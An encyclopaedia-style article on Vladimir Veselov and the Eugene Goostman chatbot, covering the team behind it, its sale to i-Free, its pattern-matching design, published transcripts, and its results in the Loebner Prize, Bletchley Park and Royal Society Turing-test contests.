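# Vladimir Veselov and the origins of the Eugene Goostman chatbot

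## Veselov's career and the making of the program, from biographies and company announcements

Vladimir Veselov is a Russian-born software engineer in the United States who led the team behind Eugene Goostman, a program that holds typed conversations in the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Such programs are called chatbots, though Veselov and his colleagues used the older word "chatterbot" in their own writing. At a contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, a third of the 30 judges mistook the program for a human after five minutes of chat. The organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

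The test is named after the English mathematician Alan Turing, who described it in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge still cannot tell after a long conversation, Turing argued, the computer is in some sense thinking. He also predicted, as Epstein, Roberts and Beber recall in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), that by the year 2000 an "average interrogator will not have more than 70 percent chance" of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The judge would then be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, and the Reading organisers took that figure as their pass mark. Turing was guessing how far programming would have come by the end of the century, not setting a threshold for thought.

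Before 2014 the regular venue for such attempts was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest. Hugh Loebner suggested it to his friend Robert Epstein in 1985 and pledged $100,000 in prize money, and the first round took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. Epstein's own history of the contest opens the volume by Epstein and colleagues. His committee dropped Turing's pairing of one person with one machine, partly because nobody could guarantee that the hidden humans and the programs were evenly matched. About ten judges instead ranked a whole row of terminals from most to least human. The program with the best median rank won that year's award, so every contest had a winner. The full $100,000 was for a program that could rank level with a human when the judges were free to raise any subject. (In 1991 they were not: each terminal had a posted topic, because the committee expected the programs to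 fall apart without one.)

### Education and employers

Almost every date in Veselov's career comes from a single paragraph at the end of a press release from i-Free, a mobile software company in St Petersburg. i-Free issued it in June 2012, just after the chatbot won a contest at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The company had bought the underlying technology seven months earlier and was selling an app that used it, so its praise of the program is less reliable than its list of Veselov's degrees and jobs. It also referred readers to Veselov's LinkedIn profile, which suggests that the biographical details came from him.

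By that account, Veselov graduated in 1991 from the Mozhaisky academy in St Petersburg, a military school for space engineers, and earned a doctorate in technical sciences there in 1997. He worked at the academy as a researcher and lecturer, developing ways to control spacecraft using artificial intelligence. In 1999 he joined Artificial Life, Inc., a Boston company. He moved to the United States in 2000 and co-founded Princeton Artificial Intelligence (Princeton AI) the next year. From 2002 he worked for Johnson & Johnson, automating analytical laboratories and processing in-vitro data. He therefore had a job in a different field for nearly the whole decade in which he and his team developed the chatbot.

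Veselov moved from spacecraft to conversational software at Artificial Life, a NASDAQ-traded company founded in 1994. In a March 2000 release, Artificial Life, Inc. (2000) listed conversational bots for customer service, shopping advice, website navigation, answering email and managing financial portfolios. Gaudiano and Kater, who worked at the company, described one of these, WebGuide, in *ALife-WebGuide* as a bot that helps users navigate a website in natural language, meaning ordinary sentences instead of menus and commands. In its own *ALife-WebGuide*, Artificial Life, Inc. told buyers that they would write the bot's responses in a "Knowledge Editor", then study reports of its conversations with visitors and fill any gaps in its knowledge base, the material from which it answered.

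Eugene Goostman, like WebGuide, answers from a hand-written knowledge base, but many chatbots built around 2000 did the same, and nothing links Veselov to WebGuide in particular. The most specific description of his job at Artificial Life is in 33rd Square's *Chatbot 13 Year Old Wins Loebner Prize* (2012), a repost of an article from Russia Beyond The Headlines. According to the article, he worked on natural language processing systems in the company's St Petersburg office. The headline is wrong (the 2012 contest was not the Loebner Prize), and the outline of his career follows i-Free's so closely that the article is hardly an independent source. It does add the detail of the St Petersburg office, which is plausible because Artificial Life had a Russian subsidiary and Veselov did not emigrate until the following year.

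Few outside sources support the rest of the biography, but those that do are consistent with it. The University of Reading described Veselov in 2014 as born in Russia and living in the United States. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) placed him in New Jersey, where Johnson & Johnson has its headquarters and where, according to a teammate, Princeton AI had its first office. The only sources for the doctorate and the spacecraft research are i-Free's paragraph and the article that follows it.

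Veselov left Johnson & Johnson sometime in the next two years. In June 2014, The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* described him as a senior developer at Amazon. He said that the chatbot had nothing to do with that job and that its development was on hold, according to *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by RUSSOFT.

### Who built it

Nobody disputes that Veselov led the program's development. Warwick and Shah, who organised the 2014 contest and dealt with him directly, list him as "lead developer" in *Interviews with Elite Machine Developers* (2016). The Reading press release called him "Eugene's creator", which is more than he claimed for himself.

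Veselov called Eugene Demchenko, a programmer from Odessa, "our main author". He told The Calvert Journal that Demchenko wrote a story about the boy when the team started work, and he told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that Demchenko devised the character. Demchenko also worked on the program's core in 2001, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test*. He had left the project by the time the newspaper reached him by telephone in St Petersburg, two days after the contest. The newspaper gave no date for his departure, but he stayed close enough to the project to write a chapter with Veselov, as first author, in *Who Fools Whom?*. That chapter, Demchenko and Veselov (2009), is the makers' only extended account of how they thought about chatterbots.

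A third member, John Denning, lived in Milwaukee during much of the work and had a job in information technology at GE Healthcare. In Milwaukee Magazine's *Mr. Turing Test Himself*, he recalled spending four to eight hours a night after work on the program's systems and knowledge base. "We finished most of it back then," he said, meaning the early 2000s. By his account, the team spent the next decade making small improvements to the same program and used contests to measure progress. Denning was speaking to a local magazine with a local angle and may have overstated his own share of the work, but his timing agrees with the other accounts.

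Sergey Ulasen's role is the least clear of the four. In a release eleven days after the contest, i-Free (2014) named him, with his surname spelled "Ullasen", as a builder of the program alongside Veselov. The company did not say when he joined or which part he wrote. In a magazine profile, Denning puts the team at seven, which leaves at least three people whom neither i-Free nor the University of Reading named.

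### When, where and what for

The accounts disagree about the beginnings of the program in several small ways, most of which come apart easily enough.

Work on the chatbot more likely began in 2001 than in 2000. Veselov gave 2001 to RFE/RL, the University of Reading and The Calvert Journal, although the Journal gave 2000 in its own text directly above the interview. His account calls for a little caution, because a 2001 start made the program exactly as old in 2014 as the boy it plays, and Veselov enjoyed pointing that out. But Demchenko's work on the core also dates from 2001, and Princeton AI was founded that year. Veselov moved to America in 2000. He may have begun thinking about a chatbot by then, or the journalist may have confused the two dates.

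Accounts differ on where the program was made. The University of Reading announced that it "was developed in Saint Petersburg", and many later accounts repeat this. But Veselov had been in the United States since 2000, before the date he gives for the chatbot's creation, and Denning was in Wisconsin. Purcell, in *Ageno Professor Part of Turing Test*, a profile of Denning for a business-school news site, writes that the program was created in the United States, Russia and Ukraine. That fits the team's known locations much better, though the information probably came from Denning and so isn't independent evidence. An organiser in England might understandably have written "Saint Petersburg", since Veselov is from the city, Demchenko was living in Russia by 2014, and the company that then owned the technology has its head office there. The university was also writing in a hurry; it later amended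 the same release to describe Eugene as a computer programme instead of a "supercomputer". Most likely, the group worked across three countries and had its company in New Jersey.

Veselov told RFE/RL that the team had set out to make a universal text-processing tool that could do more than a chatbot, such as work out the price of a complicated product like an insurance policy. By his account, Eugene Goostman began as a demonstration of that tool for the Loebner Prize, which was simple and open to anyone. Demchenko, however, told The Moscow Times that the program was a hobby for everyone involved, with "more to do with art than science".

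These two stories are closer than they sound, because some of the commercial ambition was real. Before Eugene, the team had built SARA, an animated assistant that answered visitors' questions on its website, much like the products Artificial Life sold. The insurance idea also lasted. In 2014 Denning told Milwaukee Magazine that the team was concentrating on software to help people choose health insurance, doctors and hospitals. This makes it seem unlikely that Veselov invented a serious purpose after the fact.

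Veselov and Denning both had day jobs and worked on the chatbot in the evenings. Demchenko and Veselov wrote in their chapter that such programs fail at easy puzzles partly because "chatterbots are created by amateurs" who do not care to spend time on very specialised algorithms. Veselov complained to The Calvert Journal that chatbots make no money because investors have no interest in them. The general-purpose tool found few buyers, and its makers maintained its best-known offshoot in their spare time. The man who ran the company would probably still have seen the work as a business, while the man who wrote the jokes would have seen it as a hobby.

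### Mangoost and Princeton AI

The company appears under two names. According to i-Free's biography, Veselov co-founded Princeton AI in 2001. Demchenko and Veselov's chapter in the 2009 book edited by Epstein and colleagues gives their affiliation as Mangoost, Inc.

Denning told Milwaukee Magazine that "Goostman" derives from the Russian word for mongoose, an animal the Russian members were fond of. They also wanted to call the company something like "Mangoost," but Denning persuaded them to make "Princeton A.I." the legal name to take advantage of the office's location in New Jersey. If they had agreed by 2001, the existence of a Mangoost, Inc. in 2009 seems inconsistent with his account.

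Epstein signed the book's introduction in September 2007 and described the volume as a decade in the making. The chapter's affiliation could therefore be several years older than the book, from a time when the team was still using the Mangoost name, which it liked. Mangoost may equally have been a separate company that ran alongside Princeton AI. One team member's recollections are not enough to settle the matter, but incorporation records would be. The byline does show that the two men presented themselves as a company, not just as enthusiasts, when they wrote about their work.

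### The sale to i-Free

In November 2011 i-Free bought the technology from Princeton AI through its subsidiary i-Free Innovations. Kirill Petrov, the subsidiary's managing director, said the company had come across Veselov's work while developing Android products to compete with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and had "purchased the property rights to it". i-Free did not give a price in any of its announcements. Veselov continued to develop the platform with the new owner.

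The best outside evidence for the sale comes from Warwick and Shah, who asked the developers of the five programs in the 2014 contest about their backgrounds and how their systems handled ambiguous sentences. Veselov could not provide details because i-Free owned the system and its technology. This is also one reason so little is on record about the program's later versions.

i-Free wanted the technology for Everfriends, a virtual assistant for Android phones. Cult of Mac, a technology site, described the app as the sequel to the company's first assistant, Pocket Blonde. One of its two main characters was Spoony, a white, gremlin-like alien with glowing yellow eyes. Behind the animated figure sat the usual functions of a phone assistant, from placing calls to shopping. By Petrov's account Veselov's technology also let the assistants chat with their owners about various topics. Eugene Goostman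 and Spoony were thus relatives, two characters on a shared base.

It is harder to say how well Everfriends did. In June 2012 i-Free claimed more than a million downloads from Google Play and top ratings from most users, and said that people now saw the app as a major rival to Siri, but these are the company's own figures and opinion. The only outside endorsement it quoted came from the analysts VisionMobile, who called Everfriends "a good case study for VA [virtual assistant] business models". They were praising how the app made money, not its conversation.

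Ownership also affected how i-Free described who had made the technology. In its 2012 release, the company credited the winning technology to "a team led by engineer Vladimir Veselov, in cooperation with i-Free Innovations". The following year it gave the technology to Shadow Robot, a British firm, for a "bionic man" assembled from artificial limbs and organs. i-Free (2013) then said that Veselov had developed the technology and that the company had acquired it and continued its development. VentureBeat's *World’s first bio robot runs on Russian artificial intelligence technology* went further, stating that i-Free had enhanced the technology to the point where it won in 2012. By June 2014, when the world's press was interested, the headline on i-Free's release, which did not mention Demchenko, credited the Turing test pass to a chatterbot "developed by i-Free".

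The headline overstates the company's part. In the same release, i-Free acknowledged that it had acquired a platform created by Veselov and his team, and in 2012 it had said that they had worked on the platform for more than ten years. i-Free bought it only seven months before the Bletchley Park win. The company did own the technology in 2014 and had supported it for two and a half years, while Veselov and others kept improving the program, so "Owned by i-Free" would have been accurate. Leaving out Demchenko is a worse distortion, even though he had left, because Veselov himself said the character was Demchenko's.

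The chatbot stayed at the same web address after the sale. In 2012 and again in 2014 the public could talk to it at princetonai.com, the address that The Independent's *Turing tested* printed. So many people tried after the contest that, in Denning's words, "our server melted fast". The Moscow Times mistakenly told readers that they could find Eugene on "the Princeton University website", but the university had no part in the chatbot. Denning had picked the word "Princeton" because the office was in New Jersey.

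## How the program works, from the makers' own writing

Eugene Goostman compares each message with hand-written patterns and gives a reply that its makers prepared for the matching pattern. The details come mainly from the 2009 chapter by Demchenko and Veselov, a jocular thirteen-page essay that consists mostly of advice on writing chatbots. That advice is weaker evidence of how their own program worked than the few passages that mention it. In those passages, they quote one of its patterns, print a short piece of conversation with it, note that they "use context-sensitive patterns" and boast of a slogan.

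### Patterns and reversed phrases

The method is decades older than Eugene. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, used it in 1966 for ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) gives an example of an ELIZA rule. Its first half is the pattern "0 YOU 0 ME", where each zero stands for any run of words, or none. "It seems like you hate me" matches this pattern, so the program cuts it into four pieces: "It seems like", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule's second half is a reply with a numbered gap, "What makes you think I 3 you?" Without any information about what hating is, the program puts the third piece into the gap and prints, "What makes you think I hate you?"

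Demchenko and Veselov call this trick "reversing" a phrase and think it was perhaps Weizenbaum's brightest idea. Eugene had a pattern "I am [...]", and one of its replies was "We are all [...] in some way". They print a real conversation in which a user told Eugene, whose persona was a 13-year-old boy, "I am pregnant." Eugene answered that we are all pregnant in some way. The user asked whether Eugene was pregnant too, and the program replied, "Yes, to some extent".

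They tell this as a joke, but it is also the best evidence of how the program worked. Eugene copied the word "pregnant" from the gap in the pattern into the gap in the reply, and evidently didn't check it against the character's age and sex. The template works well with most adjectives ("tired", "lonely", "confused"), producing a mildly philosophical remark that doesn't commit the boy to anything.

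A sentence often fits more than one pattern. "I am from Boston" fits both "I am [...]" and the narrower "I am from [...]", and the narrower one usually has the better reply. ELIZA ranked its patterns and used the most specific one that matched, according to *Conversational Agents* (2022). Demchenko and Veselov do not explain how Eugene chose among matching patterns.

The only description of that step is second-hand, from *Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that passed the Turing Test*, a 2025 report by Girard and Knapik, two students in Kraków who drew on a filmed talk by Veselov. They write that the program first corrects typing errors, using a hand-made list that links likely misspellings to the right word, and splits the sentence into words. A "treematcher" then picks the best-fitting pattern and opens a tree of further choices beneath it, which leads to a prepared sentence. For some patterns,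 the program picks at random among several replies to avoid repeating itself. The students do not say what makes a pattern the best fit, and they may have misunderstood details.

The talk was probably the one Veselov gave at a chatbot colloquium in Philadelphia in 2010. A HuffPost blogger who attended (2014) called Eugene a "run-of-the-mill pattern-matching chatbot" with a few extra tricks, but said its patterns were more elaborate than ELIZA's. A post on a Harvard blog, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), traced Eugene's substitutions, keyword replies and vague fallbacks to Weizenbaum. Veselov himself told The Calvert Journal that Eugene was "not like a smart system" and came with predetermined answers.

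### Why the tricks suit English

Phrase reversing takes a few lines of code in English because English words seldom change form and mostly keep a fixed order. In "The hunter killed the bear", the killer comes first and the victim last, so a pattern can identify them by position. In Russian, word endings mark who did what, and the word order can vary, so a pattern based on position would miss many Russian versions of the same sentence.

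The gaps also cause trouble in Russian because word endings change. Demchenko and Veselov give the example of the name John, which would stay "John" in "John is a boy" but become "Johna" in "There's no John here" and "Johnu" in "I gave it to John". A program that copied "Johnu" from the last sentence into the first would make an obvious mistake. To avoid such mistakes, it would need the whole Russian vocabulary in all its forms, and Demchenko and Veselov put the usual electronic dictionary at one to three million entries.

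English has its own drawbacks, including idioms and many words with several meanings. It also has many short words that differ by one letter, such as "bag", "lag", "nag" and "beg", so a program often needs context to tell which one a careless typist meant, and a fixed list of misspellings would not help.

### Keeping to a topic and changing it

Judges sometimes ask a chatbot what the conversation has been about. Demchenko and Veselov usually handled this with patterns that are active only while the program is discussing a particular theme. These patterns also let the program answer the same words differently depending on the theme. For example, it could answer "Which do you like best?" by talking about bands if the theme was music, or about teams if it was sport.

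The authors admit that the trick works only for the last topic. They do not explain why, but the program seems to keep track of the topic only through its active patterns. When the conversation moves on, another set replaces them and no record of the earlier topic remains. The authors suggest keeping a list of the topics covered in the session and occasionally working an old one into a reply. In their example, a user who lives in Princeton asks, "What does that mean?" and the chatbot answers, "Tell me more about Princeton." ELIZA had a similar device. HuffPost explains that it stored one or two of the user's earlier remarks and brought one back when nothing else applied. It is unclear whether Eugene ever kept such a list, since the authors only suggest it.

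They also wanted the chatbot to choose the subject, because they thought most people could not be trusted to provide interesting conversation. When a chatbot asks the user to pick a topic, the user usually tells it that it is boring. Their procedure starts from a list of topics, with some measure of how closely each is connected to the others. The program picks the first topic at random and checks the user's reaction. Suppose the list is sports, music, politics and business, and the user hates talking about business. Politics is close to business, so the program avoids that too and moves to music or sports. If a topic has gone well but there is nothing left to say about it, the program moves to the nearest one or goes deeper into a subtopic.

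The authors point to WordNet, a database that groups English words into hierarchical categories, as a source of such connections. They give no formula for closeness and do not claim that Eugene followed the procedure. Veselov confirmed the general approach in 2014, when he told The Calvert Journal that if Eugene had no answer, it would redirect the conversation by asking a question.

### Keywords and evasions

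Demchenko and Veselov argue that much small talk needs no understanding. A listener can react to a few emotional keywords, such as "new job", "ill" or "died", and make a suitable noise. This works best on very talkative people, who will gladly tell the same story twice. In 2014, Demchenko told The Moscow Times that chatbots similarly react to keywords, including emotionally loaded ones, and then search their databases for a fitting reply.

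A program can also easily misread keywords. ELIZA might answer any sentence containing "mother" with "Tell me more about your family". In a hypothetical example from HuffPost, it gives that reply to Saddam Hussein's promise of "the mother of all battles".

The authors recommend similar shortcuts for humour. A chatbot can recognise a joke by its opening words, ask for the punchline and then laugh or complain. It can seem to detect irony by treating every compliment with suspicion.

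Ordinary questions about daily life, such as "What did you eat this morning?" and "How old is your grandpa?", are harder because they are endless and have no fixed answers that a programmer could look up. A writer could invent a complete life for the character, which the makers consider almost impossible, or prepare evasive replies that "would not look too senseless". They observe that most Loebner Prize winners evaded questions with either extreme politeness or aggression. When asked how many of something there are, a polite program apologises for not having counted, while an aggressive one asks whether the judge is too stupid to know.

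Demchenko and Veselov thought that nobody could bear a polite chatbot for more than five minutes, but that people are usually amused by one that loses its temper when a user tries to catch it out. They coined the slogan "Blunt is Beautiful!" for this idea, which suggests the manner they preferred for Eugene.

### One message, step by step

The following example is a reconstruction, not a recorded exchange. The pattern and its reply come from Eugene. The spelling and random-choice steps follow Girard and Knapik's account, and the change of topic follows the chapter's general advice. Suppose a user types "I am tierd of politics".

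1. The program finds "tierd" in its list of misspellings, changes it to "tired" and splits the sentence into five words.
2. The sentence fits "I am [...]", with "tired of politics" in the gap. Assume that no narrower pattern fits.
3. From the replies attached to that pattern the program happens to pick "We are all [...] in some way" and fills the gap: "We are all tired of politics in some way."
4. The user has rejected politics, and business lies close to it, so the program chooses music and adds a prepared question: "What music do you like?"
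5. The patterns for music become active and those for politics switch off. If the user answers "Loud", a music pattern can catch it. If the user asks, "Why did you change the subject?", the program has no record of the old subject and must fall back on something vague.

The result could pass for a bored teenager with a mind of his own. But the same pattern would turn "I am 35" into "We are all 35 in some way", unless someone had written a narrower pattern for ages. Much of the work on such a program is finding these cases and writing the missing patterns.

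### The knowledge base

Demchenko and Veselov joke that a program one programmer can write in a month takes two programmers two months, and that three will never finish it. They therefore advise a team to divide the knowledge base into parts that people can write separately.

| Part | What it holds | Which chatbots can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Science, news, encyclopaedia, culture, riddles, common-sense questions | Any |
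| Personal knowledge | Name, age, sex, occupation, family, hobbies, opinions, emotions | One character |
| Behavioural knowledge | Etiquette, short questions, remarks, ways of opening and steering a conversation | Those with the same job, such as selling, teaching or entertaining |

The chapter offers this as a recommendation, not a plan of Eugene, though it fits what happened later, when i-Free put other characters on the same platform. Girard and Knapik report that the three programmers each took one of the three parts. The chapter doesn't mention this division of work, and the students may have mistaken its advice for an account of what the programmers did.

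The makers advise starting with the character's personality and then moving on to the knowledge bases. Next, the team tests each part separately, tests the parts together, and lets real people talk to the chatbot. It then reads the logs and fixes the weak places. Live testing should start early, because otherwise the writers waste time on phrases the program will never use. The makers also want automatic tests wherever possible, since "any knowledge base update can make another knowledge base fail".

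Veselov gave RFE/RL the same warning in 2014, that new patterns can overlap with older ones and reduce the program's overall quality. A new pattern may capture sentences that an older one had been answering well, and its author will not notice unless somebody tries those sentences again. i-Free said in its June 2014 release that the program had about three thousand recognition patterns. That makes nearly 4.5 million pairs that could in principle overlap, too many to check by eye.

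The figure of three thousand patterns comes from i-Free, which did not say how many replies went with them. Three thousand patterns can match more than three thousand sentences, because a pattern with a gap covers every sentence of the same shape. Veselov told The Calvert Journal that Eugene also used an encyclopaedia, held some basic information about countries and inventors, and could do very simple arithmetic.

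### Why the makers did not let users teach it

Demchenko and Veselov rejected the idea of a chatbot that learned from its users, although it would have spared the team much of this writing. One reason was that users would teach it obscenities, but their main objection was that even honest users would fill it with facts it could not handle.

If a user says that John's birthday is 1 January 1980, the program can store the date and repeat it indefinitely. If a user says that Bob is 35, the program can store that too, but it will keep giving his age as 35 unless it already has the information that ages change and birthdays don't. Similarly, a program that has stored the fact that Nick lives in Santa Fe may respond to the statement that he lives in poverty by objecting that he lives in Santa Fe instead. The makers call this a vicious circle because a chatbot needs more knowledge before it can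 learn than anyone can teach it by hand. They thought Cyc, a long-running project in which specialists enter common-sense facts for computers, was close to breaking out of the circle, but they would not predict when or whether it would.

The argument is sound for programs that store facts as statements, but in the same years other developers were building chatbots that learned without doing so. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) compares Eugene and four other chatbots with ELIZA and includes explanations from some of the developers. Rollo Carpenter's Cleverbot replies with things other people have typed to it. Robert Medeksza's Ultra Hal had about 3,000 hand-written rules, as many as i-Free claimed for Eugene, but they only supplemented a database of about 15 million sentences from past conversations.

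Medeksza conceded that a learning chatbot has trouble keeping a consistent personality and often gives seemingly random responses. He thought hand-written chatbots can have a clear character and a back-story but soon become predictable. Writing by hand was therefore a reasonable choice for a team that wanted above all to create a particular boy. Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that modern chatbots in general learn from the way people converse. Eugene did not, at least by Veselov's account, though its makers could learn from its conversations if they followed their own advice and read the logs.

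### The dialog controller and the unpublished code

Veselov said in the University of Reading's press release the day after the 2014 contest, "This year we improved the 'dialog controller'". He said this made the conversation far more human-like than that of programs that just answer questions. But when RFE/RL asked later that month whether the team had prepared Eugene for the test, he replied, "No, we didn't prepare at all."

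The two statements probably concern different parts of the program. The interviewer had just pointed out that judges were likely to ask about the crisis in Ukraine, and that Eugene still identified Leonid Kuchma, who left office in 2005, as the country's president. Veselov went straight on to discuss the risks of modifying the knowledge base. He seems to have meant that the team had not updated Eugene's facts, and the mistake about Kuchma supports this. Work on the controller could have changed when the program asked a question or switched topics without changing the stored facts.

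This reading is uncertain. The chapter puts the material for steering a conversation in the behavioural part of the knowledge base, so better steering may have required some of the risky editing that Veselov said they had avoided. The chapter's scheme also has no component called a dialog controller, and Veselov did not describe what the team had changed.

Neither the team nor i-Free appears to have published the program's code or a full specification. Because i-Free had bought the platform in 2011, Shah and colleagues could only refer readers to the 2009 chapter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how Eugene ranked competing patterns, how it measured the distance between topics, or what changed after the sale.

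### Writing the boy

"When making a bot, you don't write a program, you write a novel," Demchenko and Veselov conclude. The writer must invent a life for the character from childhood on and give it opinions, fears and quirks. They advise teams to put one person in charge of the personality, and compare the alternative to a book in which each author writes an episode without seeing the other episodes.

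For Eugene that person was evidently Demchenko, whose story about the boy gave the team its starting point. His native Odessa is "a city with lots of funny people", Veselov told The Calvert Journal, so the team made the boy funny too. They wanted someone who felt real and was interesting to talk to, and Veselov said they "couldn't just create a Professor Dumbledore". The boy loves Eminem, hates Britney Spears and keeps a guinea pig that squeals along to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". Details like these let the program give definite replies where it would otherwise have to be vague.

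Veselov explained in the University of Reading's release that the team made Eugene 13 because a boy of that age can claim to know anything, but nobody expects him to know everything. When RFE/RL asked whether they had chosen a teenager because people would expect less skilful answers, he said this "may have been part of the reasoning", but added that anyone can say they don't know. Critics thought the choice of age unfair. Making Eugene a schoolboy must also have saved some writing, since he has no career or marriage for a judge to ask about.

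Some of Eugene's mistakes in English may have been his developers' own, since Veselov told The Calvert Journal that English was a second language for him and many of the others. HuffPost counted the mangled grammar among the program's deliberate tricks, and it does provide an excuse when a reversed phrase comes out wrong.

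## What recorded conversations and contests show

Without the code, transcripts are the most direct evidence of how Eugene Goostman behaved. Princeton University's *Sample Chatbot Transcripts*, a handout for a computing course in spring 2006, reproduces four chats with programs on the website TuringHub, two of them with Eugene. In June 2014, The Calvert Journal and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson each published a conversation with the version then online. The Calvert Journal asked it the questions in the Proust questionnaire, which cover personal subjects such as happiness, heroes and regrets. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson tried to expose it as a program as quickly as he could.

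### The same lines, eight years apart

In the 2006 handout, Eugene tells its user, "I know you are supposed to trick me," and a moment later adds, "I still don't know your specialty - or, possibly, I've missed it?" Both lines appear word for word in each of the 2014 conversations.

Aaronson warned that there might be a newer version than the one he had found, but the contest version also used the old text. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes transcripts of ten of its conversations at the Royal Society, which contain at least four more lines from the 2006 handout, including "I'm in a great mood today" and "My guinea pig Bill sends his regards too!" Some of the material was probably even older. Eugene told Aaronson that it played games on a Celeron-667, a processor from about 2000, and it referred The Calvert Journal to AltaVista, a search engine that had closed the year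 before. This supports John Denning's recollection that the team finished most of the program in the early 2000s.

Aaronson's questions also show how the program put its replies together. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", followed by the line about his specialty. When he asked about an ant, it gave the same answer but ended with "Oh, what a fruitful conversation". (For a millipede, it answered "just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five".) Evidently the program kept a stock of closing remarks and attached them to replies chosen separately.

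When Eugene repeated a user's words, it often replaced some of them with synonyms. When The Calvert Journal asked for its idea of perfect happiness, Eugene asked for the interviewer's idea of "perfect pleasure". Such a swap helps hide the copying in a short sentence, but it made the copying more obvious in a long one. When Aaronson asked whether Turing, brilliant though he was, had trouble imagining how judges would behave, Eugene's reply included "alan turing brilliant although this guy was had trouble imagining", followed by "Oooh. Anything else?"

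Some of Eugene's answers do fit the question. When the 2006 user asked to know more about Odessa, Eugene mentioned its opera house and the giant stairs down to the Black Sea. When Aaronson asked whether Eugene demonstrated anything that ELIZA had not, it called all the later bots "weak parodies", which he conceded was sensible. One of his readers guessed that Eugene's makers had expected the question and written this reply in advance, which seems likely.

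The program did much worse with questions its makers had not foreseen. The Calvert Journal asked it 23 questions, and only about five of its replies could pass for answers. When asked for its favourite hero of fiction, for example, it said, "My friend Vova". It met most of the other questions by refusing to answer, asking a question in return or changing the subject. When asked how it would like to die, Eugene replied, "I think it was a bright idea."

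In 2006 Eugene could also drop out of character. When the user asked what a "mangoost" was, Eugene described a small, ambitious company that made language-processing tools, then added, "I am only a funny example of using these tools." This reply supports Veselov's story that the chatbot began as a demonstration of something more general. It also shows that the Mangoost name was still in the program five years after the founding of Princeton AI. In 2014, when Aaronson mentioned its creators, Eugene said that the stork had brought it. The makers may have removed the earlier reply by then, or Aaronson may not have typed the words that triggered it.

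That uncertainty affects any transcript of a program whose code is unavailable. Repeated lines are good evidence of stored text, and the camel answer shows that the program could not reliably produce a fact most children know. But a conversation follows only one path through the knowledge base, so it cannot show how many other lines there were, or whether an apt reply came from a general rule or from a sentence written for that question. A handful of published conversations also cannot give a success rate, because somebody chose which ones to publish.

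### Second place at the Loebner Prize

Eugene finished joint second in the Loebner Prize in 2001, second to Jabberwacky in 2005 and second to Elbot in 2008. "We took second place several times but never were we the winners," Veselov told New Scientist in 2012. Turing100 (2012), the blog of that year's Bletchley Park contest, quoted the article.

A typical Loebner Prize was small, with four judges and four chatbots, according to The Aperiodical's *Turing centenary Turing Test results*. Shah (2016) writes in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* that judges questioned one hidden party at a time up to 2003, but that for the 2008 contest at the University of Reading she designed a test in which they questioned two at once.

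*Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a page by the organisers on Turing Tests in 2014, credits Eugene with convincing 25 per cent of the judges in 2008. That score is doubtful and may be Elbot's. Warwick and Shah's 2015 paper describes a steady improvement since 2008 in the best machine's performance, and the best machine in 2008 was Elbot. Eugene did fool at least one judge that year, the Times journalist Will Pavia.

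### Bletchley Park, 2012: 29 per cent of what?

Eugene first won a contest on 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. The University of Reading ran the contest separately from the Loebner Prize, and the trophy came from the Colonnade Hotel, Turing's birthplace. Turing100's list of the winning team includes five people most accounts leave out: Michael Gershkovich, Selena Semoushkina, Andrey Adashchik, Igor Bykovskih and Laurent Alquier, who did the graphics.

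Owano reported that Eugene fooled the judges 29 per cent of the time. The organisers' 2014 page gives the figure as 29.17 per cent "of the Judges". That cannot be right if it means all 30 judges, because 29.17 per cent of 30 is 8.75.

The solution lies in the design of the contest, which Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, describe. They ran 180 tests of five minutes each:

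- In 60 tests the judge questioned one hidden party, which was a machine in 30 of them and a person in the other 30.
- In 120 tests the judge questioned two at once. Sixty of these paired a machine with a person, 30 paired two machines and 30 paired two people.

The paired tests therefore had 60 + (2 × 30) = 120 places for machines. If the five programs shared these evenly, each had 24 places, plus six one-to-one tests, for a total of 30 appearances before 30 judges. Seven out of 24 is 29.17 per cent, and no other fraction with a denominator of 30 or less rounds to that figure. So the score is almost certainly seven of Eugene's 24 paired tests, excluding the six one-to-one tests.

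On the same assumption, Eugene shared the screen with another program in half of those 24 tests, so the judge had no real person to compare it with. Some of its seven successes probably came from those tests. In the 60 tests that paired a machine with a person, the five programs together deceived judges only eight times, and at least one of those deceptions was by a program that told robot jokes. The machines did better in the one-to-one tests, where judges misidentified them seven times in 30. The organisers concluded that the paired test was harder for a machine, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be luck.

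The judges' accuracy varied a great deal. Turing100 reported that the best adult judge and the best child judge identified every machine and every person correctly. But a judge called Cathy was sure that Eugene was human after a conversation that Warwick and Shah printed in *Intelligent Agents*. Eugene produced the line about her specialty, ignored a question about where it came from, and accused her of putting tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys". Apparently the same Cathy had taken the joke-telling program for a person 20 minutes earlier.

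The five-minute conversations gave the judges little evidence. Matt Whitby, one of the hidden humans, recalled on Turing100 that he had sent only about three replies when his first round ended.

### The Royal Society, 2014

For the next contest, on 6 and 7 June 2014, the organisers dropped the one-to-one tests and the control pairs. Warwick and Shah (2016) describe the format in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*. Each of six sessions had five judges, five hidden people and the same five programs. A judge saw two message boxes side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a program, and had five minutes to question both. The judge then marked each as human, machine or unsure, and moved on to a new pair.

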